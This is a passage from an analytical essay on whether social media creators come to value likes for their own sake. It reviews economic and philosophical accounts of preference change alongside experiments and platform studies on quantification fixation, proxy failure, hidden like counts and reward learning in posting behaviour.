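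This argument is a useful reminder to check whether a creator's skills, costs or competitors have changed before concluding that her goals have. But it is hard to test as a general thesis. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove it directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. However, an economist who can choose the hidden commodity after seeing the behaviour can explain nearly anything. If "feeling successful" counts as something that likes bring, then all of *w* is counted as part of *r*, and value capture is ruled out by definition.

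The remedy is to name the payoff before running the test. Suppose the proposed payoff is distinction among other chemistry teachers. An experimenter could let the teacher see her like counts but hide them from her colleagues. If she keeps making explosions, her colleagues' regard was not the reason.

Stable tastes are not always the simpler assumption. To explain heroin use without a change in tastes, Stigler and Becker need a stock of "euphoric capital" and a particular shape of demand. It may be simpler to assume that a drug that acts on the brain also changes what its user wants. Models with changing reward functions rest on a similar assumption about viewers.

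Stigler and Becker also argue that habit is often sensible. A shopper who searches for a low price and then keeps returning to the same shop will gradually pay more than necessary, but she saves the cost of searching. They work out how many purchases, *n*, she should make between searches:

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

*C* is the cost of a search, *p* is the price the shopper finds, and δ is the rate at which that price gets worse with each purchase. If a search costs £5 and the item costs £10, she should search every tenth purchase when the price worsens by 1% each time, and every fifth when it worsens by 4%. A creator who reviews her format every tenth video does much the same. Between reviews, her behaviour is insensitive to rewards, like a habit, but she will respond to them at her next review.

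### Seven tests and how they fail

The table below shows which piece a creator who now makes B would pick in each test if only the explanation heading the column were true of her. Unless a row changes this, B still gets more likes and likes still pay. C is the low-craft piece from the earlier example. "Either" means the explanation gives no firm prediction. Selection has no column because it affects who is in the group, not what any member would pick. Following the same people over time, including those who leave, rules it out.

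| Test | New final goal | Money or reach | Strategy towards recommender | Habit | Learning | Weak self-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything likes bring | B | A | A | B | B | B |
| Hide the count but keep the payoff | Either | B | B | B | B | A |
| Move the likes from B to C | C | C | C | B | C | C |
| Reveal that the likes were random, but still promise them to B | B | B | B | B | A | B |
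| Observe a private choice, with no count or audience | A | A | A | Either | B | A |
| Ask what she would make if likes brought nothing | Either | A | A | A | B | A |
| Retest after months away, with likes bringing nothing | Either | A | A | A | B | B |

Removing the payoff can distinguish a changed goal from an adaptation only if the experimenter removes all of it and the creator believes it is gone. If the platform stops paying for likes but still shows popular creators to more people, a strategic creator will keep making B and wrongly appear to have adopted likes as a goal. Likes also bring a friend's admiration, which no platform can switch off.

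Hiding the like count mainly identifies creators who are tempted by seeing the number. It is a poor test of whether creators have adopted likes as a goal, because those who have may respond differently. One might still want likes she can't see, while another might only have wanted to watch the number rise. Creators can also infer the hidden count from their earnings and comments.

When the likes move to C, every creator except the habitual one switches to C, so the test identifies habit and little else. The test also has to run over many videos, because a creator who reviews her format every tenth video could look habitual for nine videos and then switch.

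Telling people that their likes were random may not separate learning from capture. If the teacher finds out that her past likes were random, she will also realise that her next explosion may get no more likes than a lesson would, so even a captured teacher would have no reason to film it. The experimenter therefore has to guarantee that B will still get 400 likes, and reveal only that they have nothing to do with quality. Even then, a creator who wanted real people's approval may lose interest in randomly assigned likes, and she will look like someone who used likes as evidence.

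Private choices are limited evidence of whether a creator has adopted a metric. A piece that nobody will see can't win likes, so a creator whose goal is likes has no reason to prefer B. A creator who makes explosions alone in her shed probably enjoys them or thinks they are good, and neither means she has adopted a metric.

Private and off-platform choices are among the better tests for viewers. Someone who has come to want quarrels should seek them out elsewhere, such as on radio phone-ins, whereas someone who merely clicks on the quarrels in front of her should not. Removing the reward is not much of a test for viewers, since nobody pays them to watch. They may still act strategically, for example by skipping a gossip video they would enjoy to keep gossip out of their feeds. A music-player experiment tested for this kind of behaviour.

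Asking creators about their values does not reveal application capture, because captured creators sincerely report their old values. Creators with weak self-control give the same answer, and the two groups also behave alike when the payoff goes or the likes move. But they should react differently to an offer of help. A creator with weak self-control knows that she chases the numbers against her own values, so she may agree in advance to hide them or to let a colleague choose her next topic. A captured creator sees no need for help, because she believes she is already acting on her values. The creator with weak self-control may also regret a popular video afterwards, while the captured creator may be proud of it. Neither sign is decisive, and many people with weak self-control, for example, also turn down help.

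### Sour grapes

Waiting and retesting requires deciding what it means for someone's old preferences to come back. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The name is confusing here because an adaptive preference is a changed preference, whereas adaptation, as the term is used in the seven explanations, doesn't change final goals.

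Elster was criticising utilitarianism, the view that social choices should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. On this view, if the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him does no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

Something similar might happen to creators, which would be another explanation that the two weights don't capture. If *w* + *r* is 0.9, the creator prefers A by 8.9 to 8.6. But if A's small audience gradually persuades her that careful work is dull, she may come to value A's craft at 7 instead of 8. She then prefers B by 8.6 to 7.9. Her goals have changed and her work has moved towards the metric, but only because she values craft less. She cares about likes exactly as much as before, so she has not adopted a new goal.

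Elster suggests a way to tell this sort of change from learning. He discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm worker doesn't want to move to the city but might prefer it after living there. If the new preference came from learning what city life is like, it should survive a move back to the country, but if it came from habituation and resignation, moving back should reverse it. For the chemistry teacher, the equivalent test would be a year in a classroom without a camera. If she comes to love careful lessons again, she more likely gave them up out of resignation, but if she still thinks explosions teach better, her preference may have come from learning.

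Elster doesn't claim this always works. Addiction can be irreversible too, and further learning can undo what someone learned earlier. Some people also prefer whatever they don't currently have. His example is a person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. A creator like that would crave likes during a year away and tire of them on returning, so a retest at either point would mislead.

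A deeper difficulty is that the old preference may never have gone away. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) separates several changes that writers often group under "sour grapes". People can give up a desire because pursuing it makes them unhappy, as the Stoics and Epicureans advised. They can form a false belief about the thing they can't have, as the fox in the fable does. They can also keep wanting it but train themselves to dwell on its faults, so that dislike hides the desire. Breakey uses this last process to explain why sour grapes reverse so quickly. When a promotion or a former lover becomes available, the person admits that the desire was there all along.

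If one of the teacher's old lessons suddenly became popular and she went back to making lessons the next day, Elster's test would suggest that her preference had adapted and then changed back. Breakey's account would suggest that she had wanted to make lessons throughout. Her quick return is some evidence for the second reading, because a lost desire would probably take time to come back. But a creator who saw lessons only as a means to an end would also return to them quickly once they became popular.

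Tools for self-control also complicate retesting. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from precommitment, in which people deliberately limit their own options. He warns that a limit can come to shape the preference that led someone to set it. For example, a creator might hide her like count because she wants to care less about it, and find a year later that she doesn't miss it. Hiding the count may have let her old goals recover, or she may have stopped wanting likes because she could no longer see them, which would make her indifference an adaptive preference.

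A platform's profit from creators who care about likes is weak evidence of how they came to care. Elster makes this point about rulers, who benefit when their subjects want little. In his view, the subjects come to want less because constant frustration is hard to bear, and the rulers' benefit is a side effect. The comparison is weaker where a company tests several designs and keeps whichever produces the most engagement. The company's benefit then helps explain why the design exists, even if nobody there set out to change what creators want.

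### Whether endorsement makes a change legitimate

Suppose the tests all show that the teacher now wants likes for their own sake and didn't before, and that she is delighted with the change. Her approval might seem to show that the new goal is really hers. This idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes she didn't. She lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense because the desire she acts on is not the one she wants to act on.

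Endorsement of this kind helps separate weak self-control from an openly held new goal. A creator who gives in to the numbers and wishes she hadn't resembles the unwilling addict, while the delighted teacher doesn't. But it is less clear why a person's higher-order desires should be decisive. Someone can ask whether the teacher endorses her endorsement, and then whether she endorses that. The philosopher Greenspan describes how Frankfurt stops the regress by requiring wholeheartedness, a clear commitment at the upper level that leads to action. That doesn't help much with value capture, because a thoroughly captured creator no longer has doubts and so may be more wholehearted than anyone.

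Higher-order desires can also come from the same pressures as the desires they are meant to judge. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she disapproves of that wish. By the test of endorsement, she should suppress the wish and wash up. Friedman thinks the wish is more autonomous than the desire to obey, and Colburn adds that her ideal of obedience could be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women few options.

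Colburn therefore holds that someone decides for herself what is valuable only if she endorses the value, or would if she thought about it, and her reflection is independent. Her reflection isn't independent if a covert influence explains her commitment, meaning an influence that would no longer explain it if she knew about it. In an example Colburn takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. The advertisements explain their desire only as long as the audience don't know about them.

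This suggests a further test, which is to tell the teacher how she changed. Someone could show her three years of statistics in which each step towards explosions followed a jump in likes. If she is dismayed and loses interest, her interest probably depended on not knowing. If she shrugs and says she noticed at the time, the influence was never covert, although it may still have been strong. Or she may be surprised but find her own reasons to carry on, perhaps that she enjoys the contest. Crisp allows for the same outcome with the ice cream. People can learn about the advertisements and still want it, but the advertisements no longer fully explain why.

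It would be reasonable to respect the goal of a teacher who carries on for her own reasons. Donald Bruckner, whose defence of adaptive preferences Breakey discusses, holds that a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she did not acquire it autonomously. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would do her real harm. That seems right, but her love of the game doesn't excuse her parents. Likewise, the teacher's endorsement is a reason not to take her new goal away, but it doesn't show that the platform changed her legitimately.

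Her approval is even weaker evidence if the change also altered the standard she judges by. A teacher who has adopted the platform's metrics as her own goals will look at her like counts and say the last three years went well. Elster uses the case of the farm worker to show the general problem. If people prefer the city when they live in the city and the country when they live in the country, they will approve of wherever they live, so their approval can't show which life is better.

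One answer is to give more weight to people who have lived both ways. For creators, that would mean asking those who have worked both with and without visible counts, including some who started with counts and some who started without. If they mostly agreed regardless of the order, their judgment would count for more than the teacher's own. Elster sees a drawback in taking this policy far. People who spent every other year in the countryside would make better-informed choices, but he thinks they would have less character.

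The teacher's earlier self would also be a biased judge. Before she posted her first video, she might have disapproved of the explosions, but she had never filmed one or seen what a class could learn from it. If she had objected to every change in her values, she would also have objected to the ones she later had good reason to welcome.

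## Why measured aims get more weight than unmeasured ones

A chemistry teacher who posts a video can soon see that 400 people liked it, but not how many understood it. Nguyen guessed that the friends who skipped the opera put steps first because steps had a number attached. If people do choose that way, the teacher could gradually show more explosions without ever deciding that likes matter more than chemistry.

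### Choices with a number on one side

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give more weight to attributes shown as numbers. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants. In most of the experiments, participants chose between two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words or pictures.

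In the first experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, one for each $100. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The five-star hotel was chosen by 51.6% of people who saw the ratings as numbers and 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers.

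The other seven main experiments found the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the option in the first column.

| Option | People compared | Its strong point is the number | Its weak point is the number | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated, dearer hotel | 1,000 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 18.6 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8 | 68.9 | 14.9 |
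| Better-connected conference site | 1,000 | 78.0 | 60.8 | 17.2 |
| Employee likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 1,000 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Worker with the better maths score | 1,000 | 66.5 | 54.5 | 12.0 |
| Charity with the better finance score | 701 | 56.7 | 41.4 | 15.3 |
| Park with the greater public benefit | 998 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 9.1 |
| The same charity, US national sample | 602 | 56.0 | 25.9 | 30.1 |

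Cohen's *h* is a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The hotel result is 0.38 and the national charity result is 0.62.

The later experiments make it unlikely that the gap arose simply because four cash symbols look cheaper than $400. The intern experiment used letter grades and percentage ranges, which are about equally familiar. In the conference experiment, people had a key that translated every verbal rating into its number, and the gap hardly shrank.

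The promotion experiment also included two groups who saw both attributes in the same format. People chose the employee more likely to advance 27.9% of the time when both attributes were numbers and 32.7% when both were words, a difference small enough to be chance. When only one attribute was a number, the share rose to 44.2% or fell to 21.8%, depending on which attribute had the number. The shift therefore came from giving a number for one attribute but not the other.

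The effect persisted when participants had money at stake. In the hiring experiment, participants picked a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. Scores in a maths game predicted trivia results better than scores in a game about angles. Participants who saw the angles score as a number relied on it more and earned 6% less. The bias helps people when the more useful information is the part given as a number.

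Chang and colleagues call this bias quantification fixation and attribute it partly to how easily people can compare numbers. To test this, they replaced 75/100 and 25/100 in the park experiment with the equivalent scores 51/68 and 23/92. With these harder-to-compare fractions, the 9-point gap became one of about 6 points in the other direction. In the national charity sample, people who said they were comfortable with numbers showed a stronger bias, but their actual skill made no difference. They found little support for two other explanations: people didn't rate an attribute as more important when it had a number, and slightly better memory for numbers didn't account for their choices.

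All 21 experiments come from one team, so independent replications would be valuable. The team planned to recruit 1,000 people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram but got 236. Their votes on a $1,000 donation showed a gap of 12.7 points in the expected direction, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

For creators, the result adds an eighth explanation for a shift towards likes. The creator whose total weight on likes is 0.9 prefers the careful piece by 8.9 to 8.6. If seeing likes as a number raises that weight by a quarter, to 1.125, she prefers the popular piece by 9.5 to about 9.1, even though she has adopted no new goal and gains no more from likes than before.

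A test modelled on the promotion experiment could detect this. Colleagues would score the craft of each piece out of ten. If she then goes back to choosing the careful piece, she had probably favoured the popular one because craft had no score. A creator who wants likes for their own sake would still choose the popular piece.

A like count is at least as easy to compare as 75 out of 100, so the bias should apply to it. The bias may be stronger on a platform, where the unmeasured quality often doesn't appear at all. But the teacher knows her own lessons far better than the participants knew two imaginary hotels. The experiments also measured single choices and didn't test whether people later judged their success by the number, which application capture requires.

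### Feeling judged by an indicator

People also care about numbers because others use them to judge people. Ohio State University's *From Measurement to Misalignment* describes studies of misalignment among psychology graduate students, schoolteachers and undergraduates. Misalignment here means pursuing an indicator in ways that harm the goal it is supposed to measure, as when a teacher drills pupils for a test and they learn less overall. The main predictor of misalignment was how much social value people thought the indicator had. The more graduate students felt judged by their publication counts, the more they pursued publications at the expense of sound science.

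In the doctoral thesis *Counting What Counts* (University of Waterloo), Klinger (2019) tested the same idea in five studies covering six indicators. The results were generally consistent with it, and generally supported a second prediction, that people feel less authentic and have lower well-being when they are misaligned.

If feeling judged by a metric leads people to put it ahead of their other aims, creators should be especially prone to this, because likes are public. But the causation may run the other way, since students who already put publication first may feel most judged by it.

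The finding about authenticity fits poorly with a complete change of goals. Someone who feels false while chasing publications apparently still has another standard and is falling short of it. A student who had fully adopted publication count as her measure of good science should feel she was doing well. The unhappy students look more like people who give in to pressure or have weak self-control, although some may have been partway through a change.

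### Rewarding a stand-in

A measure can also stop tracking its purpose even when nobody values it for its own sake. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call this proxy failure in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that basing rewards or selection on an imperfect measure of a goal tends to make the measure a worse guide to that goal. Their account covers brains, economies and ecosystems.

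In colonial Hanoi, rat catchers earned a bounty for every tail they handed in. According to the University of Bonn (2023), people soon noticed live rats without tails, which catchers had presumably released to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

Likes could stop being a good measure of learning once a platform pays for them. Suppose that an hour spent on explanation produces one unit of learning and 10 likes, while an hour spent on spectacle produces no learning and 30 likes. At first, every teacher only explains. One who works ten hours gets 100 likes and one who works five gets 50, so likes track learning exactly. Then the platform starts to pay for likes. A teacher who switches to ten hours of spectacle now gets the most likes, 300, while teaching nothing.

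None of these teachers has to value likes for their own sake, just as the rat farmers presumably didn't value tails for their own sake. Selection among channels can produce the same result. Proxy failure on a platform is therefore not evidence that creators have adopted its metrics as their goals.

The failure is often partial. The University of Bonn stresses that the pressure need not make a measure useless, and that competitive markets, among other things, can limit it. For example, if viewers leave channels that teach them nothing, channels will stop gaining from spectacle before it replaces every lesson.

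One commentary published with John and colleagues' article proposes that changing social media platforms' incentives might reduce proxy failure and the spread of negative content. This should work well on creators who only respond to incentives. Creators who have come to want likes for their own sake would respond less, unless the change also altered which posts get likes.

### When platforms add or hide a count

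Four changes to what people could see on platforms offer evidence from outside the laboratory.

| Change | Could people who posted see their own counts? | What was studied |
|---|---|---|
| X hides who liked a post, June 2024 | Yes, and the names of those who liked their posts | Likes and reposts, plus a survey |
| YouTube hides dislike counts, November 2021 | Yes | Dislikes, uploads and views |
| Instagram tests hiding like counts, from 2019 | Yes | Effects on users, including their well-being |
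| A Japanese question-and-answer site adds approval tokens, June 2018, and coupons for them, September 2018 | Only after the tokens arrived | How toxic answers were |

Creators on X, YouTube and Instagram kept their own scores throughout, so those cases can't reveal what a creator does without one.

X's change mainly affected the people who give likes. Before June 2024, anyone could see who had liked a post, and afterwards only the post's author could. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reasoned that embarrassment might have stopped people from liking posts from certain accounts. They collected 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Some came from politicians, political influencers, extremists and sex workers, and the rest from actors, singers, gamers and technology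 influencers.

Likes for the risky accounts did not detectably rise compared with likes for the other accounts or with reposts, which stayed public. In a survey of 203 X users, some, especially the better educated and better paid, said they would be slightly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group average didn't change significantly. Chuai and colleagues suggest that people may not act on their intentions. Alternatively, privacy may have encouraged some likes that people would have been embarrassed to give publicly, but discouraged others meant to display loyalty. In either case, the study is about why people give likes and does not address creators' goals.

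Hiding YouTube's public dislike totals affected how viewers used the button. The company said it wanted to discourage "dislike attacks", in which crowds drive up the number regardless of a video's quality. Viewers could still dislike videos, and creators could still see the totals. Freimane (2024), in *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, studied trending videos in the United States and Canada, using dislike data that remained available for 34 days after the change. Women's videos had received 43% more dislikes than men's. After the change, dislikes on women's videos fell by 21% relative to those on men's, and the gap closed.

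The viewers who stopped evidently cared about the public total, since they could still have told the creator privately that they disliked the video. This is a rare case of viewers pursuing a visible metric, though probably to humiliate someone.

Freimane also followed the output of 1,583 channels. Women's uploads rose by 8.4% relative to men's, and views of their videos by 15.5%. In South Korea and Japan, where there had been no gender gap in dislikes, neither uploads nor views changed detectably. A general shift in women's output is therefore a less likely explanation.

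The simplest explanation for the extra videos is that posting had become less unpleasant. It had also become more profitable, by up to $3,100 a month for the median woman in the sample, according to Freimane's rough estimate. Creators would make more videos under those conditions even if their goals had not changed.

Instagram came closer to testing the effect of like counts on the people who post. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said in 2019 that hiding the counts might make the app feel "much less pressurized". After two years of tests, the company reported little effect and made hiding optional. The artist Ben Grosser argues in *Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that the design made this result likely. Users still saw their own likes in pop-ups and notifications, and counts of comments, views and followers stayed visible. Hiding other people's likes took six taps, and users had to hide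 their own separately for every post.

The number of taps and the default setting seem to belong to the option Instagram finally released, so they don't explain the earlier test results well. The counts that stayed visible explain them better. A creator who sees her likes in a notification still has a score, and one who wants a number to chase can switch to comments. Grosser also points out that Instagram profits from engagement and offered no detailed evidence for its conclusion.

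Grosser's evidence comes from the Demetricators, browser extensions he has released since 2012 that hide the counts on social media sites. Users told him they felt less anxious, competitive and compulsive, and realised how much the numbers had driven their behaviour. But people who install such a tool already suspect that the numbers are bad for them, and Grosser describes no comparison group. Their relief also suggests habit or weak self-control more than a new final goal, since someone who wanted likes for their own sake would presumably miss seeing the counts.

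Of the four sites, only the Japanese one gave people who posted a new score. From June 2018, the site gave each user 39 tokens a week to award to questions or answers they valued, and everyone could see how many each post had earned. Three months later, the site let users exchange the tokens they received for shopping coupons.

Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, measured toxicity by how closely an answer's wording resembled posts that moderators had deleted. They treated users with public social media profiles elsewhere as approval-seekers and compared them with other users in the 15 days before and after each change. They included only answers to questions already open at the time of the change, so nastier new questions can't explain the results.

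Relative to other users, approval-seekers became more toxic by 0.22 standard deviations after the tokens arrived and by 0.49 after the coupons did. The share of their answers that moderators deleted also rose from an average of 3.2%, by about one percentage point after the tokens and by 1.5 points after the coupons.

The tokens seem to have worked by changing what people believed. Toxicity rose when the site's front page showed toxic posts that had earned tokens, but not when it showed toxic posts without tokens. Goto and Tsuru conclude that some users had been hiding their hostility and took the tokens as a sign that the whole community approved of it. These users were mistaken, since those who became more toxic gained tokens from other toxic users but received fewer overall. Someone who wanted tokens above all else might make this mistake at first, and so might someone who just wanted to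 be welcome.

There are also reasons to doubt that the same people changed. About 78% of users answered only once in the month around each change, so most of them can't be compared before and after. Goto and Tsuru found that the make-up of the two groups stayed stable, which makes a change in who was posting less likely but isn't a substitute for tracking individuals. The two groups' scores also look alike again just before the coupons arrived, so the first increase may have faded over the summer. That would be surprising if people had acquired a lasting new goal.

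The coupons were worth little. A token bought 6.76 yen of goods, so even the most successful post in the data, with 345 tokens, earned about 2,300 yen, or roughly $20 at the time. Most posts earned nothing. The larger increase after the coupons suggests that even small payments matter. Withdrawing the coupons later, while keeping the tokens, would have shown more clearly whether people wanted the tokens themselves.

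## Whether likes make people post more

The tokens on the Japanese site were new, and some users misunderstood what they meant. Likes are more familiar, and researchers have far more data on how people respond to them. Most studies of likes measure whether people post more, or sooner, after their posts do well. If they do, likes matter to them in some way, but they may want likes for their own sake, for what likes bring, or for what they can learn from likes about their audience.

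### Posting as reward learning

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) adapts a theory of how fast laboratory animals press a lever for food. In its model, posting replaces pressing the lever and likes replace food. The user decides only how long to wait between posts. Posting in quick succession takes effort, because the user has to keep finding and uploading new pictures, but waiting means missing the likes another post would have received.

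The model sets both costs against the likes that a post receives:

$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau$$

*R* is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post and *C* is how much the effort of posting deters this user. *R̄* is the user's running estimate of the average reward from posting. A positive δ means the post did better than the user expected, after allowing for effort and time.

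For a given number of likes, δ is highest when the gap between posts is √(*C*/*R̄*). If *C* is 8 and *R̄* is 2, the best gap is two days. If *R̄* rises to 8, the best gap is one day. Someone whose posts start to get more likes should therefore post more often.

Users don't know the best gap in advance, so the model has them find it by trial and error:

1. The user waits for a period that varies randomly around a current average, then posts.
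2. The likes come in and determine δ.
3. The user adjusts the average gap. If they waited longer than last time and δ was negative, the average gets shorter. If they waited longer and δ was positive, it gets longer.
4. The user also raises or lowers *R̄* in line with δ. A higher *R̄* makes the next gap shorter.

The logarithm of the average gap changes by α times δ times the difference between the last two gaps, where α is a learning rate, with a small correction for *R̄*. Suppose α is 0.1, *C* is 8 and *R̄* is 2. If a user waited two days last time, waits four days this time and gets 9 likes, δ = 9 − 2 − 8 = −1, and the logarithm changes by 0.1 × 2 × (−1) = −0.2. *R̄* falls to 1.9, which adds back 0.01, so the next gap will be about 17% shorter on average.

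### Four sites and an experiment

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over one million posts by about 4,000 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest. The others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where money was less likely to be a motive. For each person, they compared the model with a simpler one in which likes had no effect and the average gap between posts never changed.

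The learning model fit about 70% of the Instagram users better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Gaps between their posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. The researchers also sorted users into four groups by how they learned, and people in one group hardly responded to likes.

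However, a model that assumes a constant average gap between posts is a weak baseline. A gardener has more to photograph in June, and her flowers look better, so her posts and likes would rise together, and the learning model would fit her well, even if she never looked at the likes.

To test whether likes cause people to post sooner, Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment with 176 people recruited online. For 25 minutes, participants could post memes whenever they wanted and see how many likes each one got, apparently from other users. In fact, the researchers drew the numbers at random, from 0 to 9 per meme in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. The order of the halves varied between participants. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

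That result is good evidence that likes can speed up posting, at least for a few minutes. People with more Instagram followers responded less, and each like also seemed to matter less to users with many followers in the Instagram data. Likes may therefore motivate people less as they get more of them, which would be surprising if success usually led people to adopt likes as a goal.

The model covers the timing of posts but not their content. It also assumes that likes are rewarding without representing why. Its reward combines the earlier weights *w*, on likes for their own sake, and *r*, on what likes bring. A chemistry teacher who loves likes and one who needs them to sell textbooks could therefore have the same learning rate and the same gaps between posts. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that people also post to express themselves and to build relationships.

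### The Twitter boost

The 2021 Twitter experiment tested the effect of engagement on a much larger scale. Mummalaneni and colleagues studied 4.9 million users who tweeted at least once between 2 and 17 September. Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a random third of them by 16 and left the rest as a control group. The researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour from 18 September to 1 October, after the boost had ended.

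Testing whether likes make people post more requires an experiment, because people who get more likes differ from people who get fewer. Heavy users spend more time on the site and post more, so they collect more likes whether or not the likes affect them. Twitter couldn't assign likes at random without faking them, but it could randomly change how often people's posts appeared in feeds.

The boost served as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation in the engagement whose effect was being measured. On average, it brought users 456 extra engagements, and they later spent 5.98 more minutes on Twitter. If the boost affected later activity only through engagement, each engagement added 5.98 ÷ 456 = 0.013 minutes, or about 0.8 seconds.

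Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer a second method, which uses machine learning to estimate how strongly each user responds from data such as their earlier activity, followers and country. It gives an average of 8.4 seconds per engagement, about ten times as much as the first method.

The two figures are different kinds of average. Suppose one user gains one like and stays 10 seconds longer, while another gains 999 likes and stays 990 seconds longer. Together they stay 1,000 seconds longer for 1,000 likes, or one second per like. Taken separately, they stay 10 seconds and about one second longer per like, which averages to about 5.5 seconds. The first method gives most weight to the few accounts that gained huge numbers of engagements. The second counts every user equally, so it is the better guide to how an ordinary person responds, though it relies more on a statistical model.

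| Activity in the two weeks after the boost | Control group average | Added by the boost | Estimated effect of one engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589 | 6.0 (1.0%) | 0.14 |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | 0.66 (1.7%) | 0.042 |
| Likes given to others | 145 | 2.4 (1.7%) | 0.054 |
| All engagements given | 193 | 3.6 (1.9%) | 0.10 |

By the second method, it takes about 24 extra engagements for the average user to post one more tweet. Most users did not change their behaviour significantly. The most responsive 1% each spent at least 2.12 more minutes on Twitter per engagement, about 19 times the median user's increase.

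These responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, and to follow more accounts, but they used Twitter on fewer days. Mummalaneni and colleagues describe them as longstanding users who no longer visit regularly. They don't sound preoccupied with their like counts. A few likes may have just reminded them that their friends were still on Twitter.

The top 1% may also reflect where people live. In the fitted model, living in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes per engagement, far more than any other characteristic. Only about 3% of the sample lived there, but they could make up much of the top 1%. It is hard to see why likes would matter so much more to people in Mexico, so the profile of the top 1% needs checking in other data.

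The boost could also have kept people on the site by bringing them new followers, and so a larger audience for later posts. The researchers found no systematic sign that this distorted their estimates, but they could not rule it out. Their measure of engagement also includes replies. Someone who gets a reply may write back and stay on Twitter for the conversation, which has little to do with the score.

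Mummalaneni and colleagues did not investigate why some users responded more than others. They suggest that some enjoy the feedback while others hope to profit from it, although Twitter did not pay people for posts at the time.

A platform can make use of these differences without knowing whether people want likes for their own sake or just enjoy hearing from friends. The researchers propose multiplying a post's ranking score by 1 + λθ, where θ is how strongly its author responds to engagement and λ is how much the platform cares about that response. If λ were 0.5, the score would be multiplied by 2.18 for a post by an average member of the top 1%, whose θ is 2.36, and by 1.07 for a post by an average user. Such a recommender would direct likes to the people who stay on the site because of them.

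### Habit or reward

Some frequent posters appear to ignore how well their posts do. In *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that likes matter when people start posting but lose influence as posting becomes a habit that familiar surroundings trigger regardless of reward. They reanalysed Instagram data from the same photography contest and found that likes sped up posting more for infrequent posters than for frequent ones. The difference was very small, and the data did not show whether the likes had arrived before the next post.

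The researchers tracked 121 Facebook users for a week. Participants added a blank profile as a friend, and research assistants used it to check their posts about every 15 minutes from 8 am to 11 pm. They collected 1,907 posts and recorded when each reaction came in. Participants also rated how much they posted "automatically" or "without thinking".

Among people with weak posting habits, those whose last post had drawn more likes and loves posted again sooner, but reactions made no detectable difference among people with strong habits. The result was less clear when Anderson and Wood measured habit by how often people had posted in the past month. Daily posters again showed no response, but the response of people who posted twice a week fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that likes motivate occasional Facebook posters is also modest.

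People with strong habits nevertheless said that feedback mattered to them, slightly more than others did, and predicted that they would post more after a good response. This is almost the reverse of application capture, since these users said they cared about the metric but did not act on it, at least in how often they posted. Surveys asking people whether likes matter to them could therefore exaggerate how much likes affect what they do.

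People may post at a steady pace for reasons other than habit. Someone who already posts every day has little room to speed up. She may also have hundreds of earlier posts to judge by, so she learns little from the likes on one more post about how the next will do. Or she may respond to a post that gets few likes by posting something different the next day, which researchers would miss if they measured only timing.

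A change to Facebook in 2007 provides better evidence of habit. To encourage people to post, Facebook added a bar for status updates and made friends' posts more prominent. Occasional users did post more, but frequent users posted less often, although people like them predicted that they would post more. Wachtel reports in *Social media's addictive loop compels users to share mindlessly* that they later returned to their old pace. This pattern makes sense if frequent users were following a routine, which the new layout interrupted until they formed another. If they had been weighing the rewards of each post, a more rewarding site should not have slowed them down.

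Habit and reward learning can operate in the same person. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) measured both in 2,696 Twitter users. They compared seven models of the time between posts. In some, people kept to their recent pace, and in others they adjusted it to the likes they expected. The models that combined habit and reward learning fitted best, and also outperformed the model Lindström and colleagues had used.

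Turner and colleagues then checked whether habit alone could explain the data. Real users tended to post sooner after a post that did better than their recent average, but simulated users who followed only their own past pace did not. If anything, the combined model underestimated how much real users responded to likes.

Frequent posters relied more on their recent posting pace than other users did, as Anderson and Wood would expect. But there was no evidence that they learned more slowly from likes overall. In one version of the model, they seemed to react less when a post did worse than expected, so they might still respond when one did well.

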